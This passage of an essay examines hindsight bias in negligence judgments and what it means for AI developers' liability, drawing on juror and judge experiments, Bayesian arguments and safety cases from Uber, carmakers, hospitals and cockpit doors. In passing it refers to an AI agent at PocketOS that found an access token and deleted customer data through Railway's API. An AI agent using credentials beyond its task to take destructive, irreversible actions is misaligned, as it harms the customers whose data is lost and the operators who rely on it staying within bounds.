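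Within each column the estimates hardly differ, but the number of students on each side of the 10% threshold changed. Judging by the averages, the overall estimate rose from about 9% to about 13%, and this small increase went with more than twice as many findings against the city. Many students chose 5% or 15%. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some may have decided about liability first and then picked a number to match. In that case the cause could be outcome bias as much as hindsight bias, though they think the threshold distorted the numbers and not the decisions.

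Kamin and Rachlinski list other limits too. The participants were students who decided alone, without deliberating as a jury would. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the vast majority of lawsuits settle, so lawyers and their clients usually have to judge the case without a jury's deliberations. Nobody told the students that a plaintiff has the burden of proof, which may have made the effect larger. A trial also focuses people on blame in a way that a planning hearing does not.

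The difference between the hearing and the trials is about 33 percentage points, and a standard margin of error puts it anywhere from about 11 to 54. So the experiment is good evidence that knowing the outcome raised the share of findings against the city, but weak evidence of how much it did so. The small sample matters most for the warning. With about 25 students in each trial group, the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a warning that changed one juror's mind in ten. According to the paper, people in earlier experiments that reduced the bias had to state reasons for other outcomes or list supporting facts, whereas these students only had to think about them. The result is evidence against relying on a few sentences from the judge, but it doesn't show that every warning fails.

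The bridge decision was also close. If an operator had cost $10,000 a year, the threshold would have been 1%, well below the average estimate of about 9% at the planning hearing. Students might have given lower estimates if they had heard a lower threshold, but a city that refused to hire someone at that price could hardly blame hindsight for losing the case. Similarly, AI developers can plausibly blame hindsight bias if they are faulted for omitting a safeguard whose burden was near the expected loss it would have prevented, but much less plausibly if the burden was a tenth as large.

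### Mock jurors, railroads and therapists

Other researchers have found similar effects in people more like real jurors. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a lawsuit over environmental damage. A third of them, who were not told of any accident, judged whether a railroad should obey an order to stop running trains on a hazardous section of track. The others learned that an accident had happened there and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The paper reports dramatic differences between the foresight and hindsight groups on almost every measure.

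The two groups answered slightly different questions. Deserving punishment is usually harder to prove than having a good reason to obey a safety order, so this difference should have made the gap between the groups smaller. Half of the participants played the role of a juror and half gave a personal opinion as citizens. The jurors showed slightly smaller hindsight effects on liability, so taking the role seriously may help a little.

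Hastie and colleagues also varied the damage from $240,000 to $24 million and found that it made no difference. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) reports that most other research did find an effect. In one study it describes, anaesthesiologists assessed the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they believed the injury was permanent rather than temporary. Under the Hand formula, the verdict should depend on the severity that a developer could have foreseen, not the severity that occurred. The evidence is too inconsistent to say whether jurors would judge an AI developer more harshly just because an accident was disastrous.

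An experiment about therapists is the closest parallel to an AI company seeing a threatening chat. Under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents descriptions of therapists treating such patients. The therapist had done something to prevent violence, such as alerting the police, and the residents judged whether that was enough. Some residents read that the patient later became violent, some that he did not, and some read no outcome.

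Residents who knew that violence had occurred were more likely than either of the other groups to find the therapist negligent. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable. This design is stronger than that of the bypass experiments because it included a group that was not told the outcome, so giving therapists credit for a good result cannot fully explain the harsher verdicts.

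Labine and Labine compared their findings with a 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham. The meta-analysis suggested that when a task is unfamiliar, knowing that an event occurred may lead as many as 18 to 27% of observers to change their decision, for example from not negligent to negligent. This range is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 33 points in the bridge experiment, and it is still large enough to matter in a close case. Most observers, however, would reach the same decision whether or not they knew the outcome.

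Labine and Labine suspect that hindsight affected *Davis v. Lhim* (1983), a case Peters retells. A psychiatric patient fatally shot his mother when she tried to stop him firing a shotgun in his aunt's home. The mother's estate sued his psychiatrist. The only evidence that he had threatened her was an emergency-room note from two years earlier that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". A Michigan appeals court decided that she was a foreseeable victim.

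An AI company may hold many more notes of that kind. If a user hurts someone, lawyers can search months of conversations for a line that now reads like a warning. A therapist knows the patient and has a limited caseload, which makes it easier to tell a real threat from an angry remark. A company examines conversations from huge numbers of strangers, and jurors would see the one threat that someone carried out but none of the similar remarks that came to nothing. That could make hindsight bias worse than it was for the therapists, but nobody seems to have measured it. Hindsight bias would not be needed to explain a finding of negligence if a patient had named a victim and a date and the therapist had done nothing, and the same would apply to a company that did nothing about such a threat.

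### Does naming a precaution make the bias worse?

A lawyer who names an untaken precaution invites jurors to imagine the accident not happening. Psychologists disagree about how this affects the jurors' judgment. In a non-legal setting, Roese and Olson (1996) found that people who imagined a change that would have prevented an outcome also thought the outcome had been more likely in the first place. Robbennolt and Sobus (1997) found the opposite relationship in a civil lawsuit.

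York, in *Examining moderators of the hindsight bias* (2008), ran three experiments with mock jurors to resolve the conflict. The first varied how normal the defendant's behaviour was, to influence how easily jurors imagined an alternative. It gave some support to the view that imagining alternatives reduces hindsight bias, but the second experiment found no such effect. It is therefore too early to say that pointing to a missing safeguard, as plaintiffs usually do in negligence claims, adds to the bias by itself.

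York also had jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place. This made them less likely to find negligence, but it did not narrow the gap between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. A technique like that helps defendants in general, including careless ones, so the drop in verdicts against defendants does not prove that the bias was gone.

All of these experiments leave out much of what happens at a trial. Peters argues that real jurors face higher stakes, hear fuller evidence, have to answer for their views and deliberate with others, and that together these differences could weaken the bias considerably. He adds that some influences favour defendants, such as jurors' suspicion of plaintiffs' motives and the obstacles that keep many victims from suing. These are good reasons not to apply the experimental percentages directly to court verdicts. But Peters offers them mostly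 as possibilities that researchers should test, and the obstacles to suing don't make verdicts fairer for defendants who do end up in court.

### Do judges and other experts do better?

Judges hear many negligence disputes, and expert witnesses often testify about whether the defendant took reasonable care. The limited evidence on judges suggests that legal training alone doesn't remove hindsight bias.

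Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told only some of them about the harm that followed. Those who knew about the harm thought it had been more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence as a result. The judges were 31 on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience, so older, more experienced judges might be less biased. Palo Alto University summarises the experiment in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

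Knowing the outcome made the judges think the actual harm was more foreseeable, but did not significantly change how foreseeable they thought harm in general was. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the two groups understood the general question differently, because the judges who knew the outcome would have had it in mind. If the result holds up, hindsight mainly distorts beliefs about whether someone could have expected the particular accident that happened. That would fit AI cases, where developers often expect some kind of failure without knowing which.

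The same paper also explains why careful thought may not protect a judge from hindsight bias. People who learn of an event try to work out why it happened, and they give more weight to the facts that explain it than to those that pointed the other way. On this account, hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes and doesn't appear when people lack the mental capacity for that reasoning. A conscientious judge who spends longer on the case could therefore become more convinced that the accident was predictable, unless they spend some of that time considering how the same facts might have led to a different outcome.

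American judges show the bias too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found that all five had a significant effect on the judges' decisions. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of the errors, but not to hindsight bias.

The same three researchers have also found judges resisting hindsight bias. In experiments from 2005, they asked judges whether the police had probable cause, or good enough reason, for a search. Judges who knew that the search had turned up evidence ruled much like those who didn't know the result. Laypeople did worse on a related task. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search.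 They sympathised more with the plaintiff if the search had found nothing, although the result has no bearing on whether a search is legal.

Judges may be less influenced by outcomes when they rule on searches because they often decide probable cause and have many earlier decisions to compare. If that is the reason, AI developers have little cause for reassurance, because courts have few precedents on what counts as reasonable care in building or deploying a model. Judges might improve at these cases as precedents accumulate.

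Experts outside the law have a mixed record of resisting hindsight bias. In a 1988 study that Peters describes, physicians and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for each of several real cases. Of those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it but had to rank the diagnoses as if they did not. An expert witness who says that any competent engineer would have seen a failure coming may be making the same mistake in good faith.

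Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. The novices showed significant hindsight bias and the professionals did not. A simple attempt to make people aware of the bias worked for the novices, unlike the warning in the bridge experiment. But the researchers describe the study as exploratory, and they split each group across three conditions, with an average of fewer than 20 people from each group in each condition. The study could therefore have missed a bias of ordinary size among the professionals.

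### Blame for AI harms

No published experiment appears to have compared people's judgments of the same AI safeguard with and without the knowledge that harm followed. The closest recent work is about who gets blamed.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases of accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the instances where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the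 researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company.

Everyone in the experiment knew about the harm, so it can't show how much that knowledge affected their judgments. But it suggests that in AI cases, even if hindsight makes an accident look more preventable, the developer may not get all the extra blame, since jurors may also decide that the user or the victim should have seen it coming.

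Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) rated the developer as more blameworthy than the human user or the AI, and as better able to foresee the outcome. These ratings may be fair, since a developer usually knows more about its system than a user does. But the study didn't compare people who knew the outcome with people who didn't, so we can't tell from it whether hindsight bias affected the ratings.

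A direct test would be easy to design with three groups of participants. The first could read what Railway knew in early April 2026, including how its customers' scripts relied on immediate deletion, and say whether it should add a 48-hour delay. The second could read the same facts along with what happened to PocketOS, and say whether Railway had been careless not to add the delay. The third could read instead that an agent had caused a different accident. If the third group criticized the missing delay much less than the second, that would suggest the delay stood out only because of what happened to PocketOS.

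### Language models as judges

People increasingly ask language models to evaluate decisions, and researchers have begun to test whether the models show hindsight bias, though mostly with questions unrelated to negligence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) covers 30 biases, including hindsight bias. The hindsight test checks whether a model's estimate moves towards the true value after the model has been shown that value.

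*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used a design closer to Fischhoff's. Six model configurations estimated the likelihood of various outcomes of everyday situations. In separate conversations, the models were first shown the outcome and then asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside.

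Jhang mainly tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce this and several other biases. Across 45 preregistered tests, only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. Asking for several estimates therefore does not look like a reliable way to reduce these biases. The most relevant work Jhang cites is by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias. None of these experiments asked a model to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care.

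A language model has a practical advantage over a juror because someone can show it only what the developer knew before the accident, whereas a jury in a negligence case almost always knows that somebody was harmed. This works only if the accident is absent from the model's training data. If it is present, telling the model to disregard it may not be enough, since Jhang also cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) that found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of an outcome.

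## When is it rational to learn from the outcome?

Hiding an accident from the judge, human or machine, also hides evidence of carelessness. Careless people have more accidents than careful ones, so someone who has just had an accident is more likely to be careless than someone picked at random. Wittlin (2016) complains in *Hindsight Evidence* that American courts sometimes use this evidence and sometimes exclude it, and almost never explain why. A judge who gives the accident the right weight is not biased, even though the defendant looks worse as a result.

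Bayes' rule gives the right weight to put on an accident as evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 20% of AI developers are careless and have a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, while careful developers have a 1% chance. Out of 1,000 developers, about 10 of the 200 careless ones and 8 of the 800 careful ones have an accident this year. So 10 of the 18 developers with accidents, or about 56%, were careless. A judge who knew only these figures should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to 56% on learning of an accident. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the accident alone would be enough to prove carelessness.

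Nobody has figures like these for AI developers, and small changes to them matter a great deal:

| Share of developers who are careless | Yearly accident risk if careless | Yearly accident risk if careful | Chance of carelessness after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 56% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| 20% | 5% | 2% | 38% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 93% |

In the last row, reasonable care almost eliminates the danger, so an accident is strong evidence that someone was careless. The legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because of negligence. Wittlin compares a fatal heart attack after surgery with a sponge left inside a patient. The heart attack is the worse outcome, but it is weaker evidence of negligence because it also happens to the patients of careful surgeons. A customer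 database left online without a password is more like the sponge, while a harmful reply from a language model is probably more like the heart attack, since careful developers can't prevent all of them.

The judge also has to start from a sensible estimate of how likely the developer was to be careless. Wittlin reports that Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng would have civil courts start from even odds, to be neutral, whereas she would start from the actual rate of wrongdoing. In the example above, a judge who started from even odds would be assuming that half of all developers are careless, and would arrive at 83% after counting the accident.

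The accident matters less as other evidence comes in. Suppose that 80% of careful developers test for a certain failure before release, but only 20% of careless ones do. If the records show that this developer ran the test, the chance that it was careless falls from 56% to about 24%. Wittlin adds that counting the accident gives defendants a reason to produce such records. Plaintiffs still can't rely on the accident alone, because a court can hold it against them if they should have better evidence and don't produce it.

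An outcome can also help a court check a witness's story. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver and said the man had reached into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges ruled that the jury should not hear this, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenters answered that it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. On Wittlin's reasoning, the dissenters were right that it was relevant. Similarly, if a developer says that its filter was running when a harmful reply got through, the reply is some reason to doubt that claim, unless logs show whether the filter was running.

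### When the court already knows what the developer did

Once a court has the code, the test results and the messages, the accident adds no evidence about the developer's conduct. It also doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. He has a 52.6% chance of losing, and whether the bet was prudent does not depend on where the ball lands.

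But the accident can be evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose an accident would cost $20 million and a fix would cost $800,000 a year, so the fix is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an accident is above 4%. Experts think the chance is either 1% or 5%, and have no reason to prefer either figure. Their best estimate is 3%, and the developer reasonably leaves out the fix. Then the accident happens. The accident was five times as likely if the 5% figure is right, so the experts should now put the odds at five to one in favour of 5%, and their best estimate rises to about 4.3%.

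The developer should now install the fix, but it wasn't careless to leave the fix out earlier, because it had no reason for the higher estimate before the accident. That decision would be harder to defend if a $50,000 test could have shown beforehand which figure was right. Knowing the answer would have been worth about $100,000 on average in the first year, so a reasonable developer would have run the test.

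After an accident, a judge may also suspect that the developer knew more than it admits. The accident suggests that the risk was high, and a high risk suggests that people who worked with the system every day had noticed it. The second inference fails if nobody could have noticed the risk. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, separates this rational use of an outcome from hindsight bias about other people, which he thinks is also real.

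### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden gives two arguments that hindsight bias is often perfectly rational. He defines hindsight bias as being more confident that the earlier evidence supported a conclusion when one knows the conclusion is true.

One reason to learn from the outcome is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence. A long-serving railway employee has seen things that no briefing for jurors can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so if a train derails, the evidence that jurors haven't seen probably pointed towards a derailment.

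The other argument applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because the judge may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. The analysis puts an exposed person's chance of getting the cancer at 99.9% with one version of the step and 0.1% with the other. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version was very probably correct. Jurors who hear experts disagree about an AI system's test results are in a similar position.

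Hedden doubts the obvious reply that a perfectly rational person would already know what the evidence supports. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a flawless reasoner proves a theorem and is then told that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle logical errors in 99% of people. She should no longer be certain of her proof, although it is correct. Jurors are not flawless reasoners anyway, and Hedden argues that learning from the outcome is a sensible response to their limits. He concludes that attempts to remove hindsight bias from courts may be misguided.

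That conclusion is too strong. Hedden shows that estimates should often move toward the outcome, but he doesn't show how far, and he accepts that people may move them too far or for bad reasons, such as protecting their self-esteem. His argument also doesn't cover outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, and they still rated the decision lower when the patient died.

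The evidence on hindsight bias itself is harder to interpret. In *Hindsight Bias*, an introduction to his early work, Fischhoff recalls designing his tasks to separate the bias from genuine learning. But most of his students read a false outcome and had no way to check it, so part of the shift he measured in their judgments could have been a sensible response to bad information.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tried to show, not just assume, that the shift in people's judgments after a bad outcome is a distortion. In their first experiment, 169 Americans read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers lodge near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that a downpour "nobody saw coming"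 flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and Ms. Russel more negligent than the other participants did.

One flood is evidence about a river, so raising the estimated risk slightly could be rational. Thinking that she should have known is harder to justify when nobody saw the downpour coming. Kneer and Skoczeń also found that the outcome had much less effect when the same people judged both versions and could consider whether it should matter. They take this as evidence of bias. It is fairly good evidence, although people who see both versions may just want to look consistent.

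Negligence law raises another problem for Hedden's second argument. If a court can't tell what the earlier evidence supported, even with experts' help, perhaps a reasonable developer couldn't have either. In that case, the court's uncertainty is a reason to excuse the developer, unless the developer had the expertise to read its own data correctly and didn't make the effort.

### Rational and irrational parts

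*Decomposing Hindsight Bias* (Kelman, Fallas and Folger, 1998) divides the bias into three parts. Suppose a juror learns that an AI agent has deleted a customer's data. In primary bias, the juror now gives the deletion a prior probability of, say, 6% instead of 2%. In secondary bias, the juror believes they would have said 6% before hearing of the deletion. In tertiary bias, the juror believes the developer was unreasonable not to have said 6%.

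In experiments by Kelman and colleagues, people who could easily calculate the prior probability did not revise it when they learned the outcome. People revised it only when they couldn't work it out, or were told that the outcome came from some imperceptible feature of the situation rather than from chance. Kelman and colleagues conclude that primary bias may often be rational.

This division is useful, but it gives little support to a finding of negligence, which depends on the tertiary judgment. If the danger came from a feature no one could perceive, a juror is right to revise the probability but should not blame the developer for missing it.

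Wittlin thinks Kelman and colleagues sometimes give outcomes too little weight. They say that if a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day turns out dry, the dry day should not count against the forecaster. Wittlin agrees only if we know that no meteorologist could have predicted the dry weather. Otherwise a dry day is slight evidence of a poor forecast, since poor forecasters are wrong more often.

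The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends secondary bias. It argues that people who are unsure what they used to think, and who trust their own judgment, should conclude after an event that they had expected it more than they realised. A reader objected that an earlier estimate should not be replaced with one based on later information. The objection is correct about the estimate itself, but a person's best guess about what that estimate was can still change. Guessing is unnecessary if a developer wrote down its estimate at the time.

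### Accurate judgments can still distort behaviour

Pelled (2023) argues in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* that a court that learns rationally from accidents may still encourage the wrong amount of care. The paper does not settle whether hindsight is a bias. For example, the evidence of a driver's speed may be imprecise but correct on average. Because fast driving causes crashes, a court that also treats the crash as evidence will estimate a higher speed than the other evidence indicates. Drivers who keep to the limit can then expect courts to overestimate their speed if they crash, so some will drive more slowly than is useful just to avoid liability.

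If a court has no other evidence and counts the accident as evidence of carelessness, it will hold all 18 developers with accidents liable, including the 8 that were careful. If it ignores the accident, the chance of carelessness stays at 20% and the 10 careless developers pay nothing. Counting the accident produces fewer mistakes, but careful developers then pay for every accident they have. In practice, a plaintiff usually also has to prove a specific careless act, which protects some careful developers.

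Pelled concludes that courts should disregard outcomes in most cases. He makes exceptions for outcomes that could count in the defendant's favour as well as against, and for situations in which people would otherwise take too little care. Where a court can't exclude the outcome, he would adjust the legal standard to allow for the resulting bias. AI developers might fall under the second exception if victims often fail to sue or can't get the evidence they need. That would weaken the case for ignoring accidents when judging developers, but nobody has yet measured how often either problem occurs.

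### Foresight bias

Estimates made before an accident can also be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that have not happened yet, as if "what has not happened will not happen", and call this a foresight bias. Peters noted in 1999 that researchers had not tested whether foresight or hindsight estimates are closer to the truth. The bridge experiment couldn't answer that question because the bridge and the flood were invented. The students who knew about the flood may have made the better estimate.

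A company has reasons to underestimate a risk, because it earns the revenue from an early release while other people may suffer much of the harm. A period without accidents also reassures managers more than it should. A developer with a 5% yearly chance of an accident has an 86% chance of going three years without one. In the earlier example, three years without an accident should lower the chance that a developer is careless only from 20% to about 18%.

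Peters points out that if foresight estimates are too low, judging in hindsight might give companies a better incentive to take care. But it would also hold them to a standard that a reasonable person would not have thought right at the time, and Kamin and Rachlinski object that negligence law is not supposed to do that. Whether a developer was negligent depends largely on who underestimated the risk. If every informed person did, the developer was not negligent, even though the public had too little protection. If outside experts or the company's own staff gave higher estimates, as in the internal warnings that plaintiffs cite against OpenAI, the company can't assume that its own low estimate was reasonable.

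### Moral luck and the same verdict without the harm

Some people think outcomes should affect blame even when they don't affect the quality of the decision. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of moral luck. In Kneer and Skoczeń's example, Frank and Su both drive to work alert and within the speed limit, but a child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies. If people are responsible only for what they can control, a principle associated with Kant, Frank is no more to blame than Su. Most people agree when they see the two cases side by side, but people who see only Frank's case tend to judge him more harshly than people who see only Su's case judge Su.

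Opinions about punishment depend more directly on the outcome. In the experiment with Ms. Russel, participants thought she deserved more punishment when the flood happened, and their views of the risk and her negligence explained only part of the increase. Luck also matters in negligence law, since a careless developer whose system harms nobody owes no damages. But luck should affect only whether the developer has to pay, not whether its conduct is judged careless.

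A judge can check for hindsight bias by asking which facts would have led an informed person to the same verdict if no harm had followed. Suppose the agent at PocketOS had never found the access token, and an engineer had reviewed Railway's service in late April 2026. The engineer would still have found that the API lacked the dashboard's undo and that a customer had recently lost a volume. Those facts support the criticism of Railway. But that customer had complained less than two weeks earlier, and other customers' scripts relied on immediate deletion. A fair reviewer might have told Railway to quickly add a delay before API deletions, without calling it careless for not having done so already.

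The facts do not have to have been public before the accident. A warning that the developer ignored still counts even if investigators found it only because somebody was hurt, since a reviewer who knew about it could have held it against the developer on the day it was sent.

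## What have simple safety fixes cost in cars, aircraft and hospitals?

To judge whether a developer should have added a safeguard before an accident, a court has to know how much the safeguard would have cost and what problems it would have caused. Engineers and doctors have often learned this by trying safeguards. The purchase price was usually easy to estimate. It was harder to foresee false alarms, warnings that people learn to ignore, new ways for a system to fail, and risks that the fix moved somewhere else. But some companies that cited such problems as their reason for leaving out a safeguard had also left out measures with no hidden drawbacks.

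### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Two months later, Fortune (2018) reported that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, but that its automatic braking system was disabled. Leaving that system on sounded like a simple fix.

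*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a fuller explanation. It is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber had made two decisions about braking. One was to delay hard braking by one second when nothing else the software had found could prevent a collision. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there.

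That worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's self-driving cars had 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these, but it accepted that a short delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development.

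Removing the delay would also have achieved less than it seems. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also limited how abruptly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that with that limit but no delay, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been below 25 mph, but the car would also have braked more violently at every false alarm.

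Uber also decided to turn off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle also ended with no impact or a much slower one. But leaving Volvo's system on would have taken some engineering. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

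Uber solved these problems after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency, working out with Volvo which system should take priority, and gradually removing the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had kept its cars off public roads for nine months and then restarted on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Before the crash it had tested at up to 45 mph. The false-alarm rate at that speed is still unknown, so we don't know how much the fixes would have disrupted testing before the crash.

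The false-alarm problem does not excuse everything Uber left out. The delay was tolerable only if the operator was watching the road, and Uber had weakened that protection. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Uber knew what the second person cost because it had been paying for one. That person had mostly made notes, but could also have spotted hazards and kept the driver alert.

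Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. In the year before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, their occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The operator in that crash was streaming a television show and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

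Uber's braking rule is also hard to defend. After the one-second check, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Fear of false alarms can't explain this, because Uber relied on the same check when it let the software brake hard. A safety inspector could have criticised all three omissions the day before the crash.

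### Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars

Carmakers have had to solve the false-alarm problem for millions of customers, with good results. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, adopted a rule requiring more capable systems in new cars from September 2029. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year, or roughly $23 a car, and save at least 360 lives a year.

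These systems sometimes brake suddenly with no obstacle ahead. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 drivers complained of this. Six of them reported a collision with minor injuries. Most drivers who experience a false alarm probably never complain to a regulator, so the true number of false alarms was likely much higher, but it would have to be enormous to cancel out the benefit of halving these crashes.

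NHTSA's rule includes two tests for unwanted braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if its automatic braking adds more than 0.25 g, about a quarter of the hardest braking a car can manage on a good dry road. The tests cover two situations known to confuse sensors, but they can't measure how often a car brakes wrongly in everyday traffic. A car that braked for nothing once in 100,000 miles could easily pass both. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if every car had that fault, it would happen 30 million times a year.

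A manufacturer can nearly always prevent a particular crash by making the system more sensitive. After someone dies, that looks as simple as changing one number in the software. But whether the change is worth making depends on how many crashes it would prevent and how many false alarms it would cause across the whole fleet. Manufacturers can estimate both numbers using data from test drives and customers' cars, so a company that never collected the data has little basis for dismissing calls for a more sensitive system as hindsight.

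### Hospital alarms

Bedside monitors in hospitals already measure heart rate, breathing and oxygen, so adding an alarm costs almost nothing, but a false alarm can affect how staff respond to the next one. Over 31 days in 2013, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

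In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that 87% of patient alarms in intensive care, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to a new alarm when they had faced more of these in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay. But ignoring some alarms is sensible when nearly all of them require no action, and a nurse who does so will eventually miss a real one. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death.

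Suppose a patient dies because a monitor's alarm limit was too loose. The family's lawyer may be right that a nurse could have set a tighter limit in seconds, and that it would have saved the patient. But if the hospital had used the tighter limit for everyone, nurses would have heard many more alarms and might have been slower to reach this patient or another. As with the glaucoma test, we can learn little about the burden of using a precaution on everyone from how easy it is to use on one patient.

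Some hospitals have improved matters by removing alarms. A heart unit at Boston Medical Center switched off warnings that needed no response and made the remaining heart-rate alarms urgent ones that a nurse had to deal with. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the hospital reported no harm to patients as a result. By 2014, when it published these figures, the problems caused by excessive alarms were well known, so a hospital that kept its monitors' factory settings could have foreseen them.

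### Cockpit doors

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, stronger cockpit doors seemed an obvious precaution. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required them in *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), a rule Congress had told it to issue without asking for public comments. The doors had to withstand handgun bullets, grenade fragments and blows 50% harder than those in the toughest existing door standard. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* gives the official cost estimate as $12,000 to $17,000 per door, and $92.3 million to $120.7 million for the airlines over ten years, including fuel to carry the extra weight.

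The FAA knew that a stronger cockpit door could create new dangers. The door still had to let air through if the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and let pilots out and rescuers in after a crash. Someone also had to be able to get in if both pilots fell ill. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside could type an emergency code, and the door would unlock after 15 seconds unless a pilot moved a switch to LOCK. That disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could repeat it. Without this override, a hijacker could have gotten in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code.

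On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit while the plane was cruising over France. The co-pilot, who had a severe mental illness, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the ground. All 150 people on board died. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reported that the cockpit recorder had picked up the captain's requests to come in and then violent blows on the door. It concluded that regulators had "not fully considered" a threat from inside the cockpit.

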